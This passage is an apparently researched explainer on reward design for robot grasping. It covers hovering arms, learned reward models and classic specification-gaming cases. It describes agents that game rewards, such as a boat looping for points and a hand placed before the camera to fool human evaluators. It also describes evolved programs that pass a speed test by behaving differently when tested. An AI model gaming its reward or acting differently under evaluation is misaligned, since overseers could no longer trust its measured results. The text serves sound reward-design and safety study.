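Suppose the target for the cube is 20 centimetres above its starting point. If neither attempt moves the cube, both receive −0.20. If one attempt knocks the cube 5 centimetres sideways, it ends about 20.6 centimetres from the target but 5 centimetres from where the other attempt left it, and the attempt that moved it receives about −0.16. Under the ordinary distance reward, knocking the cube sideways would have lowered the agent's reward. The algorithm also learns from the attempt that ended closer to the target only if that attempt succeeded or the two ended near each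 other, which keeps the agent from settling for a position short of the target.

In a maze with misleading dead ends, the agent found the target in all five training runs with this method, in one of five with hindsight replay, and in none with the ordinary distance reward. The researchers did not test grasping. In the hardest mazes, the method required carefully choosing how close two attempts had to be for the algorithm to use both.

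**Giving the helper rewards to other policies.** *Learning by Playing* (Riedmiller, Hafner and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent that learns several simple tasks alongside the main one, such as touching a block, moving it or bringing it near another block. Each task has its own policy and its own sparse reward. A scheduler switches between these policies during an episode, and every policy learns from the experience they all collect. When the policy for moving a block leaves the gripper beside it, the lifting policy can start from there and is much more likely to discover a lift.

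Training separate policies for the main task and the helper tasks can make use of closeness to the object without rewarding the main policy for hovering. On a real robot, Riedmiller and colleagues used helper rewards for opening the fingers, closing them and being near a block, but rewarded the lifting policy only for lifting. The robot learned to lift the block in about 1,200 episodes, or ten hours, and succeeded in all of about 50 trials. In simulation, the method also learned to stack two blocks, while a standard algorithm that received only the stacking reward failed completely. A version that learned the helper tasks without switching to their policies was slower and less reliable.

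**Requiring progress on the real task.** Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2024), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, describe a method called HEPO. It trains two policies at once. One learns only from the shaped reward, which the paper calls the heuristic reward. The other maximises the sum of the task return J and the heuristic return H, on the condition that

J(second policy) ≥ J(heuristic policy)

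Each policy collects half of the data, and both learn from all of it. The algorithm increases the weight of the second policy's task reward if that policy falls behind on the task, and lowers it again if the policy moves ahead, so the designer does not have to choose a fixed balance between the two rewards.

The researchers tested HEPO on 29 simulated tasks, most of which involved manipulation with two robot hands. They scaled the results so that a random policy scores 0 and the average policy trained on the benchmark's own shaped reward scores 1. Each figure below is the average over the middle half of the training runs.

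| What the policy learned from | Score |
|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.17 |
| Shaped reward only | 0.98 |
| Task and shaped rewards added together | 0.84 |
| Task reward with potential-based shaping | 0.02 |
| HEPO | 1.13 |

HEPO cannot guarantee that the agent will stop hovering. If both policies hover and the task reward is given only for success, both have a task return of zero. Hovering then satisfies the condition, so the algorithm does not give the task reward more weight. In a second experiment, twelve graduate students wrote rewards for a robot arm that had to open a cabinet. HEPO improved on ordinary training with nine of the twelve rewards, but with the other three, both methods scored zero. Two of those three rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet because of a sign error.

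### What designers use now

Many systems from 2025 and 2026 start from behaviour that already works, so they don't have to search for a first success. *DexRepNet++* (2026) trains a grasping policy to copy demonstrations, then improves it by reinforcement learning with rewards for approaching the object, lifting it and bringing it to a target. A policy that can already grasp collects the later rewards from the start, so it is less likely to keep hovering for the approach reward.

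Some designers leave out the reward. In one experiment, *Support2Sim* trained policies only to copy a script, using 3,000 scripted demonstrations for each of four tasks. Random disturbances during the demonstrations made the script correct errors, so the policies also learned to recover from them. They succeeded in 91.0% of trials from new starting positions. A policy trained this way has no reward to exploit, but someone must first write a script that can do the task.

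A script that only partly works can still be useful. Classmethod's finger policy only had to learn the corrections that stopped the bottle slipping, because the script already approached, closed and lifted in the right order.

Sparse rewards are common on real robots. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) gives the example of HIL-SERL, which uses a small image classifier to decide whether the robot has succeeded. *DenseReward* (2026) instead trains a network to estimate progress from images. In one recording, its reward fell when the robot failed to grasp a ball and rose again when the robot recovered and picked it up. Such a network can misinterpret the images and give the wrong reward.

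Shaped rewards remain common in simulation. *COWBOY* (2026), which trains robots to handle objects with the whole body, rewards the hand for approaching an object, touching it, lifting it and bringing it to a goal. The lifting condition requires the object to be off the table and within 15 centimetres of the palm and every fingertip. A separate, stricter test for success requires the robot to raise the object at least 10 centimetres and bring it to its goal.

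### Sparse or shaped rewards

The case for sparse rewards is that learning can be guided without making the guidance part of the goal. Demonstrations, hindsight replay and helper policies bring the agent closer to its first success, but the main policy still receives reward only for completing the task. Poor guidance slows learning but doesn't make hovering the best policy.

A mistake in a shaped reward can change the best policy and is easy to miss. Knox and colleagues point out that shaping can speed up learning while lowering the best performance the agent can reach. They judged that 13 of 19 published papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars used shaping, such as rewards for staying near the centre of the lane or never changing lanes.

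Sparse rewards also leave the agent free to find its own method. When Riedmiller and colleagues trained a real robot to bring a block to a given place, it learned to drag and push the block as well as carry it. When they replaced a block in the stacking task with a banana-shaped object, the same helper rewards still worked. A reward written around a particular grasp might have needed new distances and weights. Andrychowicz and colleagues say that writing a good shaped reward can take so much knowledge of the task that scripting the behaviour directly would be about as easy. OpenAI's *Ingredients for robotics research* recommends the sparse versions of its robotics tasks because they are more realistic.

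The argument for careful shaping is that it works well when an agent learns from scratch. Across HEPO's 29 tasks, agents trained on the benchmarks' shaped rewards scored 0.98, while agents trained on the task reward alone scored 0.17. Most designers cannot wait for a theoretically optimal policy, so a slightly biased reward that produces a grasp is more useful to them than a correct one that does not. A staged reward also requires no demonstrations.

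Such a reward can also be quick to write. With ordinary training, five of the twelve students' rewards did about one and a half times as well as the benchmark's carefully adjusted reward. But four of the twelve produced no success, so a quickly written reward needs testing before anyone relies on it.

These results conflict less than they seem to. The distance rewards that failed for Andrychowicz and colleagues were very simple, and they noted that successful applications without demonstrations usually had more complicated rewards. The task rewards that did badly in the tests of HEPO were used without demonstrations or hindsight replay. The experiments show that good shaping beats a sparse reward used alone, and that a sparse reward with one of these aids beats crude shaping. Neither experiment compared good shaping against demonstrations on the same grasping task.

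Some recent systems combine the two approaches. *Beyond Pixels* gives a reward of 1 for success and adds potential-based shaping learned from a few demonstrations. Tan and colleagues also add potential-based shaping to a success reward. Potential-based shaping scored 0.02 in the tests of HEPO, but Lee, Hong and Agrawal used each benchmark's existing shaped reward as the potential. The benchmark's designers had written that reward to be collected at every step, not to estimate how close a state was to success. The score shows that a badly suited potential can leave an agent with almost nothing to learn from, but it is not strong evidence against combining the two approaches.

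The choice therefore depends mostly on what the designer already has. If someone can demonstrate or script the grasp, a sparse reward with demonstrations is the safer starting point, because it removes most of the need to reward closeness. If the agent has to learn from scratch in a simulator, a staged reward is more practical, as long as a scripted grasp scores higher than the best hover and the designer chooses the final policy by its success rate.

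## When the reward is read from camera images

The formulas so far need the exact positions of the gripper and the object, which a simulator supplies. A real robot usually has only its cameras, so designers train a network, called a learned reward model, to score the images. An arm can hover because the model scores hovering too highly, even if nobody wrote a reward for being close.

### The hand between the camera and the object

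The best-known case comes from an experiment without any hand-written reward. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips of an agent, each one to two seconds long. The person chose the better clip, or called the two equal or impossible to compare. A reward model then learned to give each step a reward that would explain these choices:

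P(person prefers clip 1) = e^(R₁) / (e^(R₁) + e^(R₂))

R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards for clips 1 and 2. If they are equal, the model predicts a 50% chance that the person will choose clip 1. If R₁ is higher by 1, it predicts a 73% chance. Training adjusts the model to make its predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

Meanwhile, ordinary reinforcement learning trains the policy to maximise the predicted reward, and new clips to compare come from the policy's latest behaviour. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make.

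The method can also teach an agent to fool the person. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same work, describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but instead moved between the object and the camera. The evaluators were watching flat video, in which a hand in front of an object looks much like a hand around it. If the camera is a metre from the object and the hand is 5 centimetres in front of the object, the hand looks only about 5% larger than it would at the object. Clips of this position looked like good grasps, so the reward model learned to score it highly and the policy learned to move the hand there.

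The hand's reward came from people's comparisons, and no formula measured its distance to the object. Krakovna and colleagues attribute the behaviour to errors in the human feedback, and they treat badly designed shaping as a separate cause of specification gaming. Their description of the hand as "hovering between the camera and the object" makes the case easy to confuse with an arm that hovers for a proximity reward.

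A second camera at the side would distinguish the two cases. It would show an arm that hovers for a proximity reward right beside the object, while a hand that only appears to grasp the object in the first camera's images may be well in front of it. A larger success bonus can outweigh a proximity reward, but it would not prevent the false grasp, because the evaluators would count that grasp as a success.

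OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth easily. The learning algorithm did not need to change, because the error came from what the evaluators could see.

Christiano and colleagues also found that people have to keep giving feedback while the policy trains. When all the comparisons came from the beginning of training, the reward model captured only part of the task. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same movements. As the policy changes, it reaches situations that the early clips did not show, and the reward model may score them wrongly.

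### Scoring how far along a task looks

Comparing clips for every new task takes people's time, so researchers now train general reward models on large collections of robot videos. These models receive a video and an instruction, such as "pick up the cube", and many estimate progress from 0 at the start to 1 at completion.

In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a progress model on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, as well as videos of people. They labelled frame t of a successful demonstration with a progress of t/T, where T is the total number of frames. The model also has a separate output for success, which it learns from the last frame of each successful demonstration.

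With labels of this kind, a gripper poised at an object can score highly. Suppose a demonstration lasts 100 frames, and the open gripper is around the cube at frame 60. That frame gets a label of 0.60 because the demonstrator went on to finish the task. If an arm stops in the same position, the model receives almost the same image at every step and may score each one at about 0.60. If the designer uses this score as the reward per step, the arm collects a total of 66 by hovering for 110 steps. This recreates the proximity reward, so the designer needs the same break-even calculation as before. Rewarding only changes in progress, as in the discussion of the semantic trap, removes most of the reward for hovering but does not correct errors in the model's estimates.

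Camera images can also miss what matters most in a grasp. *RARM* lists small changes in contact, grasp stability and forces among the details that a colour camera may not show. Fingers that surround a cube without touching it can look almost the same as fingers holding it.

The training videos make this worse. Most robot datasets contain mostly successes, so a model trained on them gets few examples of an arm reaching an object and then failing. Liang and colleagues therefore play parts of successful videos backwards, with falling progress labels, and train the model to prefer successful attempts to failed ones. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) cut successful videos short or pair them with instructions for a different task. Their model scores each whole episode from 1 to 5, where 4 means the robot missed only one minor requirement.

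*DenseReward* goes further by producing new failures in a simulator. To create a missed grasp, its software shifts the point the gripper aims for, so that the fingers close on air. The progress label rises until the failed attempt and then falls. On the paper's own test set, the model's average error was 0.081, compared with 0.230 for the larger RoboReward model and 0.366 for Robometer. The comparison favours DenseReward, because the test labels follow its own rules for how progress should fall after a failure. Its failure types do not include an arm that reaches the object but never tries to grasp it. One of its control tests also measured how close the gripper came to the object, and a hovering arm would score well on that measure.

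### Scoring movement instead of position

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dream2Reward* that a progress score can stay high after a robot stalls or makes a wrong move, because the scene still looks as if the task is well under way. Their model scores the latest movement instead. It uses the recent frames and the instruction to predict how the scene would change over the next half second if the attempt were going well, then compares this prediction with the actual change. Both changes are measured in a network's internal representation of the images, not in centimetres.

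The comparison has two parts. Direction runs from 1, for a change exactly as predicted, to −1, for the opposite change. Size is the smaller of the two changes divided by the larger, so it is 1 when they match and close to 0 when the robot barely moves or moves far too much. The reward is

direction × size − 0.3 × (1 − size)

| What happens in half a second | Direction | Size | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
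| The predicted change | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Half the predicted change, in the right direction | 1 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Almost nothing | about 0 | about 0 | −0.30 |
| The predicted amount of change, in the opposite direction | −1 | 1 | −1.00 |

An arm that hovers without moving therefore loses about 0.3 per step, however close it is to the object. The agent can receive a different figure, because Zhang and colleagues subtract the average reward of some early episodes and rescale the result. If those episodes averaged less than −0.3, hovering would earn a positive reward. In a task that ends on success, a designer should check the sign after this adjustment.

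The researchers compared their model, Dream2Reward, with Robo-Dopamine, the progress model of Tan and colleagues, on two simulated tasks, closing a drawer and closing a microwave. Agents trained with Dream2Reward succeeded almost every time on both tasks, while agents trained with Robo-Dopamine solved neither. Late in training on the microwave task, the model's reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, differed from the true success rate by 0.001 for Dream2Reward and 0.222 for Robo-Dopamine. The 20% of saved Robo-Dopamine policies with the highest reward succeeded 0.5% of the time. Neither task requires a grasp, so the experiment does not directly test hovering.

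Grasping did matter in the real-robot tasks, such as moving a cucumber to a plate. Zhang and colleagues had each reward model score the same recorded attempts and used the scores to guide the same pretrained policy.

| Guidance for the policy | Successes in 200 trials |
|---|---|
| None | 34 (17%) |
| Robo-Dopamine | 45 (22.5%) |
| Robometer | 56 (28%) |
| Dream2Reward | 69 (34.5%) |

Dream2Reward's gain over the unguided policy is unlikely to be due to chance. Its lead over Robometer is small enough that chance could explain it, although Dream2Reward was ahead on all four tasks. In recordings of failed attempts, the progress scores often stayed high after a stall or a drop, while the Dream2Reward score fell.

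### Paying only for new, confident progress

*RARM* also rewards progress, but more cautiously. The designer supplies one video of a successful attempt. The model compares the robot's last few frames with every part of that video and finds the best match. If the match lies 60% of the way through, estimated progress is 0.6. The robot receives a reward of 1 if the match is good enough to trust and the estimate is higher than any earlier one in the episode, and no reward otherwise.

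An arm that waits beside the cube therefore earns the reward for arriving only once. But it loses nothing by waiting, so it still needs a reward for success to make the grasp worthwhile. In simulation, the researchers added the task's own success signal. As a small side effect of the rule, a robot that advances in many small steps earns more than one that advances in a few large ones, because every new record earns a reward of 1, however large the advance.

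The threshold for a trustworthy match comes from comparing parts of the demonstration with one another. It guards against failed attempts that produce a series of weak matches, which can look like progress. The researchers compared one successful and one failed attempt at folding cloth. The failed attempt earned half as much reward as the successful one when the threshold was used, and about 1.89 times as much when it wasn't.

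On a real two-armed robot, the researchers improved a large pretrained policy with three different rewards. The table gives the number of successes in 30 trials after 90 training episodes.

| Task | Before training | Reward for success only | Robometer | RARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 10 | 23 | 20 | 29 |
| Pick an eraser out of a box | 5 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Hand an object from one arm to the other | 2 | 14 | 5 | 23 |
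| Fold clothes | 2 | 7 | 9 | 25 |

RARM helped most with folding clothes, where the robot almost never succeeded by accident and a reward for success gave it little to learn from. In the handover task, training with Robometer did much worse than training with no progress reward. A dense reward with unreliable scores can therefore be worse than a sparse one.

### A robot that opens the wrong drawer

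Designers usually trust a learned reward if the model scores successes above failures and the robot's success rate rises during training. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a failure that neither check catches.

Their simulated robot had to open the middle drawer by at least 54 millimetres. The upper drawer was already partly open, and the researchers counted a wrong-object failure if the robot failed at the task and pulled the upper drawer out by more than another 20 millimetres. Their starting policy, which had learned by imitation, opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of episodes and the wrong one in 14.1%.

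They trained copies of this policy with different rewards, for 5,040 episodes each. In the main experiment, Robometer used eight frames to estimate whether the robot had succeeded. It gave this score only once, at the end of the episode, so the robot could not collect extra reward by waiting. The table shows the change after training, in percentage points, over 512 test episodes for each policy.

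| Reward used in training | Opened the right drawer | Opened the wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer's success score | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward's score | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True completion, from the simulator | +13.9 | +1.6 |

When the reward was true completion, the change of 1.6 points was within the margin of error. The task, starting policy and training method were the same in each case, so the learned rewards caused the increase in wrong-object failures. The success rate rose under every reward, so a designer who watched only that rate would have missed the increase in these failures.

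The policies behaved the same way on a real robot arm, without further training. Over 120 trials each, the starting policy opened the wrong drawer 8.3% of the time, the policies trained on Robometer did so 24.2% of the time, and those trained on true completion did so 10.0% of the time. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with true completion.

Liang and colleagues had already noticed this weakness in RoboReward, which often gave its highest score when a robot picked up the wrong object. This ended the episode too soon and reinforced the mistake. In their test on a real robot, training raised success from 20% to 55% with RoboReward and to 85% with Robometer. The drawer experiment showed that Robometer could make the same kind of error.

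### How a good accuracy score hid the problem

One common measure of a reward model's accuracy is how often a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing gets .5 and a perfect model gets 1. Robometer got .850 on the starting policy's episodes, but this fell to .539, barely better than guessing, when Luo and colleagues compared successes only with wrong-object failures.

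The overall figure is an average over two kinds of failure. Of the 424 failed episodes, 72 opened the wrong drawer. In the other 352, most of which made little progress, Robometer had an easy job and got .914:

(72/424) × .539 + (352/424) × .914 = .850

The easy comparisons account for 83% of the weight, so the model looks accurate whether or not it can tell one drawer from another. In another test, the researchers changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, but Robometer still gave higher scores to episodes in which the robot had opened the middle one. This suggests that it could not tell the drawers apart.

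Accuracy is still worth measuring, because when Lee and colleagues trained simulated robots on versions of their reward model, the versions' accuracy correlated with the robots' success rates at 0.83. On a real robot, training with RoboReward raised success at moving a toy monkey from 5% to 50%, and at opening a drawer from 10% to 80%. When a person gave the rewards, the robot reached 75% and 90%. This is compatible with the wrong-drawer result, because a reward can increase both the success rate and the rate of one particular failure. Neither average accuracy nor the success rate measures how often that failure occurs.

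### Which outcomes become more common

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula from earlier work on training with a penalty for change. Suppose training maximises the average score, but subtracts a penalty, weighted by a number β, as the policy moves away from its starting behaviour. The best policy then makes each kind of episode more or less frequent according to its score:

new frequency ∝ old frequency × e^(score/β)

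The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to" and appears because the frequencies still have to add up to 100%. When β is large, training changes the policy only a little, and an outcome becomes more common if its average score is higher than the average for the outcomes it could replace.

In the drawer task, wrong-object failures can replace any other outcome. Robometer's average score was .61 for these failures, .64 for successes and .32 for all episodes together. Because wrong-object failures and successes both scored far above the average, both became more common, replacing failures that made little progress. Wrong-object failures increased even though successes scored highest.

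In a second task, a robot had to stack a red cube on a block while a similar cube lay nearby. The starting policy chose a cube by its position, so wrong stacks took the place of correct ones. Wrong stacks would become more common only if they scored higher than correct ones. Before training, the researchers predicted that wrong stacks would increase in one of three arrangements, where they averaged .67 and correct stacks averaged .55. Training raised wrong stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and eliminated them in the other two. The rule held in all nine studies of this kind, and seven of the predictions came before training.

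The researchers also based a repair on this rule. After each simulated episode, they copied the final scene and the other frames, put every object the instruction did not name back where it had started, and rendered the images again for Robometer to score. An opened upper drawer now appeared untouched, so the average score for wrong-object failures fell from .61 to .19, below the overall average of .27. Training with these scores raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, about the same as training on true completion. On the real robot, the resulting policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials.

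Simpler fixes did not work. Training more gently only slowed the increase. Giving no reward whenever another object moved also failed, because successful attempts often nudged the other drawers. When the researchers rendered the images a second time without resetting the objects, the increase returned, so the benefit came from the reset.

Re-rendering would not stop an arm from hovering. An arm that waits beside the cube has not moved any other object, so the new images are the same as the old ones and the score does not change.

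### Would training make hovering more common?

The rule itself does apply to hovering. In this invented example, a reward model gives each episode one score at the end. Most early episodes are failures far from the cube, which score 0.1. Hovering scores 0.6 and a successful lift 0.9. At first, 80% of episodes are ordinary failures, 15% are hovers and 5% are successes, so the average score is 0.215. Hovering and success both score above this, so both should grow. The formula gives these shares:

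| Amount of training | Ordinary failures | Hovering | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| A little (β = 0.5) | 55% | 28% | 17% |
| More (β = 0.2) | 15% | 34% | 51% |
| A lot (β = 0.1) | 0.5% | 13% | 87% |

The share of episodes in which the arm hovers more than doubles, then starts to fall once the average score passes 0.6, because hovering scores below the average from that point on. A designer who stopped at β = 0.2 would see success rise tenfold and might not notice that the arm now hovers in a third of its episodes.

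Either of two changes to the example makes hovering last. If the model scores a hover at 0.95, as if it were an excellent grasp, hovering reaches 75% of episodes at β = 0.2 and 83% at β = 0.1. Success still rises at first, from 5% to 19%, and then begins to fall. If none of the early episodes succeeds, the formula cannot make success more common, and hovering takes up 96% of episodes at β = 0.1 even with its original score of 0.6. The formula also leaves out new behaviour that the agent can discover in real training.

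The example assumes one score per episode. If the model gives a reward at every step, the designer has to compare total returns instead, as with a hand-written reward.

### What to check before training

The check Luo and colleagues recommend needs one round of test episodes from the starting policy. They used between 120 and 512 episodes, far fewer than the 5,040 in a single training run. The simulator or a person labels each outcome, and the reward model scores it. For a grasping task, hovering and grasping the wrong object should each have a separate label. Any failure that scores above the average for competing outcomes is likely to become more common, and the designer should change the reward before training.

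A policy that starts from random movement seldom reaches the object, so its episodes may contain no hovers to score. The designer can record hovers with a script or by remote control, as with the tests for hand-written rewards. Useful recordings include an open gripper around the cube, a closed gripper beside it, and a gripper between the camera and the cube. Each recording should last a full episode, and its score should include any rescaling used in training.

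If the model is also used to detect success, that use needs its own evaluation. Robometer's published recipe ends an episode once the estimated chance of success passes 0.6. In one set of drawer episodes, this rule counted 89% of wrong-object failures as successes, but only 73% of real successes. A detector that made the same error when the arm hovered near the cube would end the episode and reward the arm as if it had lifted the cube.

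During training, the designer needs a measure of success that does not depend on the reward model. In simulation, this can be the cube's height. On a real robot, a person can watch a sample of episodes from a second angle, or a sensor can measure the gap between the closed fingers, which shows whether something is between them. The designer should also score and label new episodes as the policy changes, since the agent may find a rewarding position that did not occur in the first round.

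## How hovering compares with the classic cases

Many of the well-known examples of specification gaming come from one list. In April 2018 Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, merged several collections into a table of 30 examples and added a form for anyone to submit more. By April 2020, Krakovna and colleagues had collected about 60. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of the list, has 62, the newest from 2021.

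Each entry in Krakovna's list has a short description, an original source and, in most cases, the name of the person or collection that supplied it. Krakovna includes a behaviour only if it is clearly a hack, which excludes agents that merely do badly and surprising solutions that achieve what the designer wanted. An arm that hovers because it is stuck in a local optimum is merely doing badly, so it wouldn't qualify.

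None of the 62 entries describes an arm that hovers for a proximity reward. The closest are the bicycle that rode in circles and the soccer agent that vibrated beside the ball. The other famous cases involve four kinds of mistake: intermediate rewards that the agent can collect endlessly, wrong measures of the outcome, deceived observers, and faults in the simulator. These are similar to the causes that Krakovna and colleagues discuss.

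### Rewards the agent can collect without end

CoastRunners is a video game in which players race boats around a course. Players earn points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe an agent that learned to play the game with this score as its reward. They had assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race, and had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

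The agent found an isolated lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It drove in a large circle, timed to hit each target just as it came back. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way around the track. Its average score was still 20% higher than human players' scores, and higher than any boat could get by completing the course normally.

The calculation is the same as for a hovering arm. In an invented example, the course has 30 targets worth one point each, a circuit of the lagoon takes 10 seconds and earns 3 points, and the race lasts at most 300 seconds. A boat that finishes earns at most 30 points, while one that circles until time runs out earns 90. Finishing would score higher only if it came with a bonus of more than 60 points. A longer time limit would raise the required bonus.

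Krakovna and colleagues describe the points for targets as a shaping reward. But according to OpenAI, the points were the game's own score, and its post mentions no separate reward for finishing. If there was none, the designer would have had to add one as well as turning the points into potential-based shaping. The shaping alone would have added up to the same total on every route, so every route would have been equally good. A hovering arm usually has a reward for finishing already, even if it is too small.

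At least six other entries on the list describe an agent that repeats one rewarded event or stays in one rewarded place. A Lego robot from 2004 is especially similar to a hovering arm. It could turn left, turn right or move forward, and it received reward for staying on a track. It learned to reverse along a straight section by alternating left and right turns, which kept it on the track without having to follow a curve.

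### Wrong measures of the outcome

Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot arm that had to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red brick's bottom face. The arm raised that face by turning the brick over instead of picking it up.

In the original paper, Popov and colleagues cover the incident in part of one sentence, writing that the agent flipped the brick because of "a grasping reward calculated with the wrong reference point on the brick". They also published a video of their failures, which may be the source of the other details.

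The case looks more like hovering in the original wording than in the retelling. Flipping the brick earned the reward for grasping, which was only a step toward stacking. If the faulty reward had values similar to those in the final version, stacking would have earned four times as much per step, and flipping was an easy way to collect an intermediate reward. But some of the paper's agents trained on grasping alone, and for them flipping the brick would have earned as much as lifting it and probably been easier.

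According to the paper's table of rewards, a brick can be 3 centimetres above the tabletop only if the arm is holding it. That was no longer true when the height was measured from the wrong point on the brick. Krakovna and colleagues suggest also requiring the brick's top face to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of stories, describes a very similar mistake. In digital evolution, a program creates many random variants of a design, scores each one with a formula called a fitness function, and breeds the next generation from the highest-scoring ones. The fitness score has the same role as the return in reinforcement learning, except that it usually rates a whole attempt at once.

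Peter Krcah used this method to breed simulated block creatures that could jump. His first fitness function was the greatest height a creature's centre of gravity reached. It produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but occasionally it produced tall towers that scored well without moving. Krcah then changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that started closest to the ground.

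Some of the new creatures were extremely tall, and their jumping scores were nearly ten times higher. Krcah watched them and saw that they were falling rather than jumping. Each had a few large blocks on top of a long, thin pole. The creature kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air.

Both rewards measured the height of one fixed point on a body, and turning the body over raises that point without lifting the whole body. Measuring the height of whichever point is lowest at each moment would have prevented this. The same precaution applies to a reward for lifting a long object such as a bottle, because an arm might raise only one end.

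### Deceived observers

The simulated hand was rewarded for moving between the object and the camera because people watching flat video mistook its position for a grasp. A year earlier, Clark and Amodei had suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the boat going in circles. It might well have, since anyone watching can see that a boat is not racing. It is much harder to tell from one angle whether a hand is holding an object.

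A trained network can make the same kind of mistake. According to *Specification Gaming Examples*, a reward model for the game Montezuma's Revenge rewarded a movement that seemed to lead to grabbing a key but didn't. In another entry, a robot arm had to push an object onto a marker, and a classifier judged success from images. The arm moved in a peculiar way that the classifier's training had not covered, and the classifier gave a success probability of 1.0 although the object was not on the marker.

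An automatic test can also fail this way, as Charles Ofria found in an experiment that Lehman and colleagues describe. Ofria studied digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and mutate, and wanted to prevent them from evolving to copy faster. After every mutation, the system paused, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying speeds held steady at first but later began to rise.

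The test environment always supplied the same inputs. Some mutants stopped copying themselves when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then copied themselves quickly everywhere else. Ofria changed the inputs to match the ones the organisms normally received. Mutants then evolved to perform their speed-increasing tasks only some of the time. A mutant that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking speeds in the normal environment and deleting any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

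These cases deserve a separate group because they call for a different repair, although they could all count as wrong measures of the outcome. The people who judged the hand needed a better view, and rewriting a formula would not have helped them. Ofria's rule for deleting fast mutants was also sound, but it relied on measurements from an environment that differed from the normal one.

### Faults in the simulator

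The sliding walker comes from a 2019 video by Code Bullet, who makes videos about programming. The simulated walker was supposed to learn to walk, but it pushed one leg into the other, and a quirk of the physics engine produced phantom forces that slid its body along the ground.

Robert Feldt's 1997 attempt to evolve braking software for aircraft landing on a carrier ended in a similar way. The aircraft hooks onto a cable attached to two drums, and the software controls the pressure on the drums. A good solution stops the aircraft quickly without putting too much force on the aircraft, the cable or the pilot. Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately.

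Lehman and colleagues explain that these solutions created forces too large for the computer to store. The values rolled over to zero, so the simulator sometimes recorded no force and gave a perfect score to a solution that would have been disastrous on a real carrier.

The case of the moved table is harder to classify. The list's source for it is a 2018 bug report about FetchPush, a simulated task in which an arm has to push a block to a target position on a table. The agent, trained with hindsight experience replay, got the block to the target by moving the table.

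The reward was probably sparse, as it is by default in OpenAI's robotics tasks. According to the current documentation from Farama, which maintains the task, the block has reached the target when it is less than 5 centimetres away. If the target is a fixed point in the room and the table carries the block there, the agent receives the same reward as if it had pushed the block.

Shaping therefore probably had nothing to do with the moved table. A sparse reward removes the incentive to hover, but an agent can still exploit gaps in the success test, and this test did not check whether the table had moved. The fault could lie with the test or with the simulator, which let the table slide. Fastening the table down in the simulator is simpler than adding the check to the test.

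Krakovna and colleagues argue that failures caused by simulator bugs are relevant to real robots, because the bug matters less than the designer's false assumption, and designers make false assumptions about the real world too. For example, a traffic management system might exploit a security flaw in the routing software that its designers never considered. Hovering requires no such flaw, so a real arm can wait beside a real cube just as well as a simulated one can.

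### The cases side by side

The fourth column of the table compares what each agent did with what its designer wanted, because none of the accounts proves that the agent found the behaviour with the highest possible reward.

| Case | What earned reward | What the designer wanted | Did it earn more than the wanted behaviour? | Would potential-based shaping have prevented it? | Would a better success test have prevented it? |
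|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hovering, large proximity reward | Being close, at every step | A grasp | Yes | Yes, as the best policy | No |
| Hovering, stuck in a local optimum | Being close, at every step | A grasp | No | Not reliably | No |
| CoastRunners boat | Hitting targets | Finishing the race | Yes | Only with an added reward for finishing | Only if it replaced the score as the reward |
| Flipped brick | Height of the wrong point on the brick | A grasp, then a stack | As much as a lift, probably less than a stack | Partly | Yes |
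| Falling "jumpers" | Height of the block that started lowest | A jump | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hand before the camera | Looking like a grasp | A grasp | Probably about the same | No | Yes, with a better view |
| Organisms that stopped copying | Copying slowly during the test | Copying no faster anywhere | Yes | No | Yes, in the normal environment |
| Moved table | Block within 5 cm of the target | A push | About the same | No | Yes, but fastening the table is simpler |
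| Sliding walker | Presumably, moving forward | Walking | Unknown | No | Only if it checked how the walker moved |
| Aircraft brakes | Low calculated force | A quick, gentle stop | Yes | No | Only if it caught impossible forces |

Potential-based shaping would have helped in few of these cases. It leaves the best policies the same as under the task's own reward, which helps when that reward is sound and the shaping is at fault, as with the hovering arm, but not when the task's own reward makes the wrong behaviour the best one.

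The flipped brick is only a partial exception. If the flip earned an intermediate reward, potential-based shaping would have given that reward once and taken it back by the end of the episode, so a proper stack would have earned more. But if the potential had used the same wrong point on the brick, flipping would still have counted as progress, and the agent might have practised it for a long time.

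A better success test would have helped in most of the cases where shaping would not have, but it would not prevent hovering. In the cube task, the test already correctly counts hovering as a failure, but the arm still earns a good return without lifting the cube.

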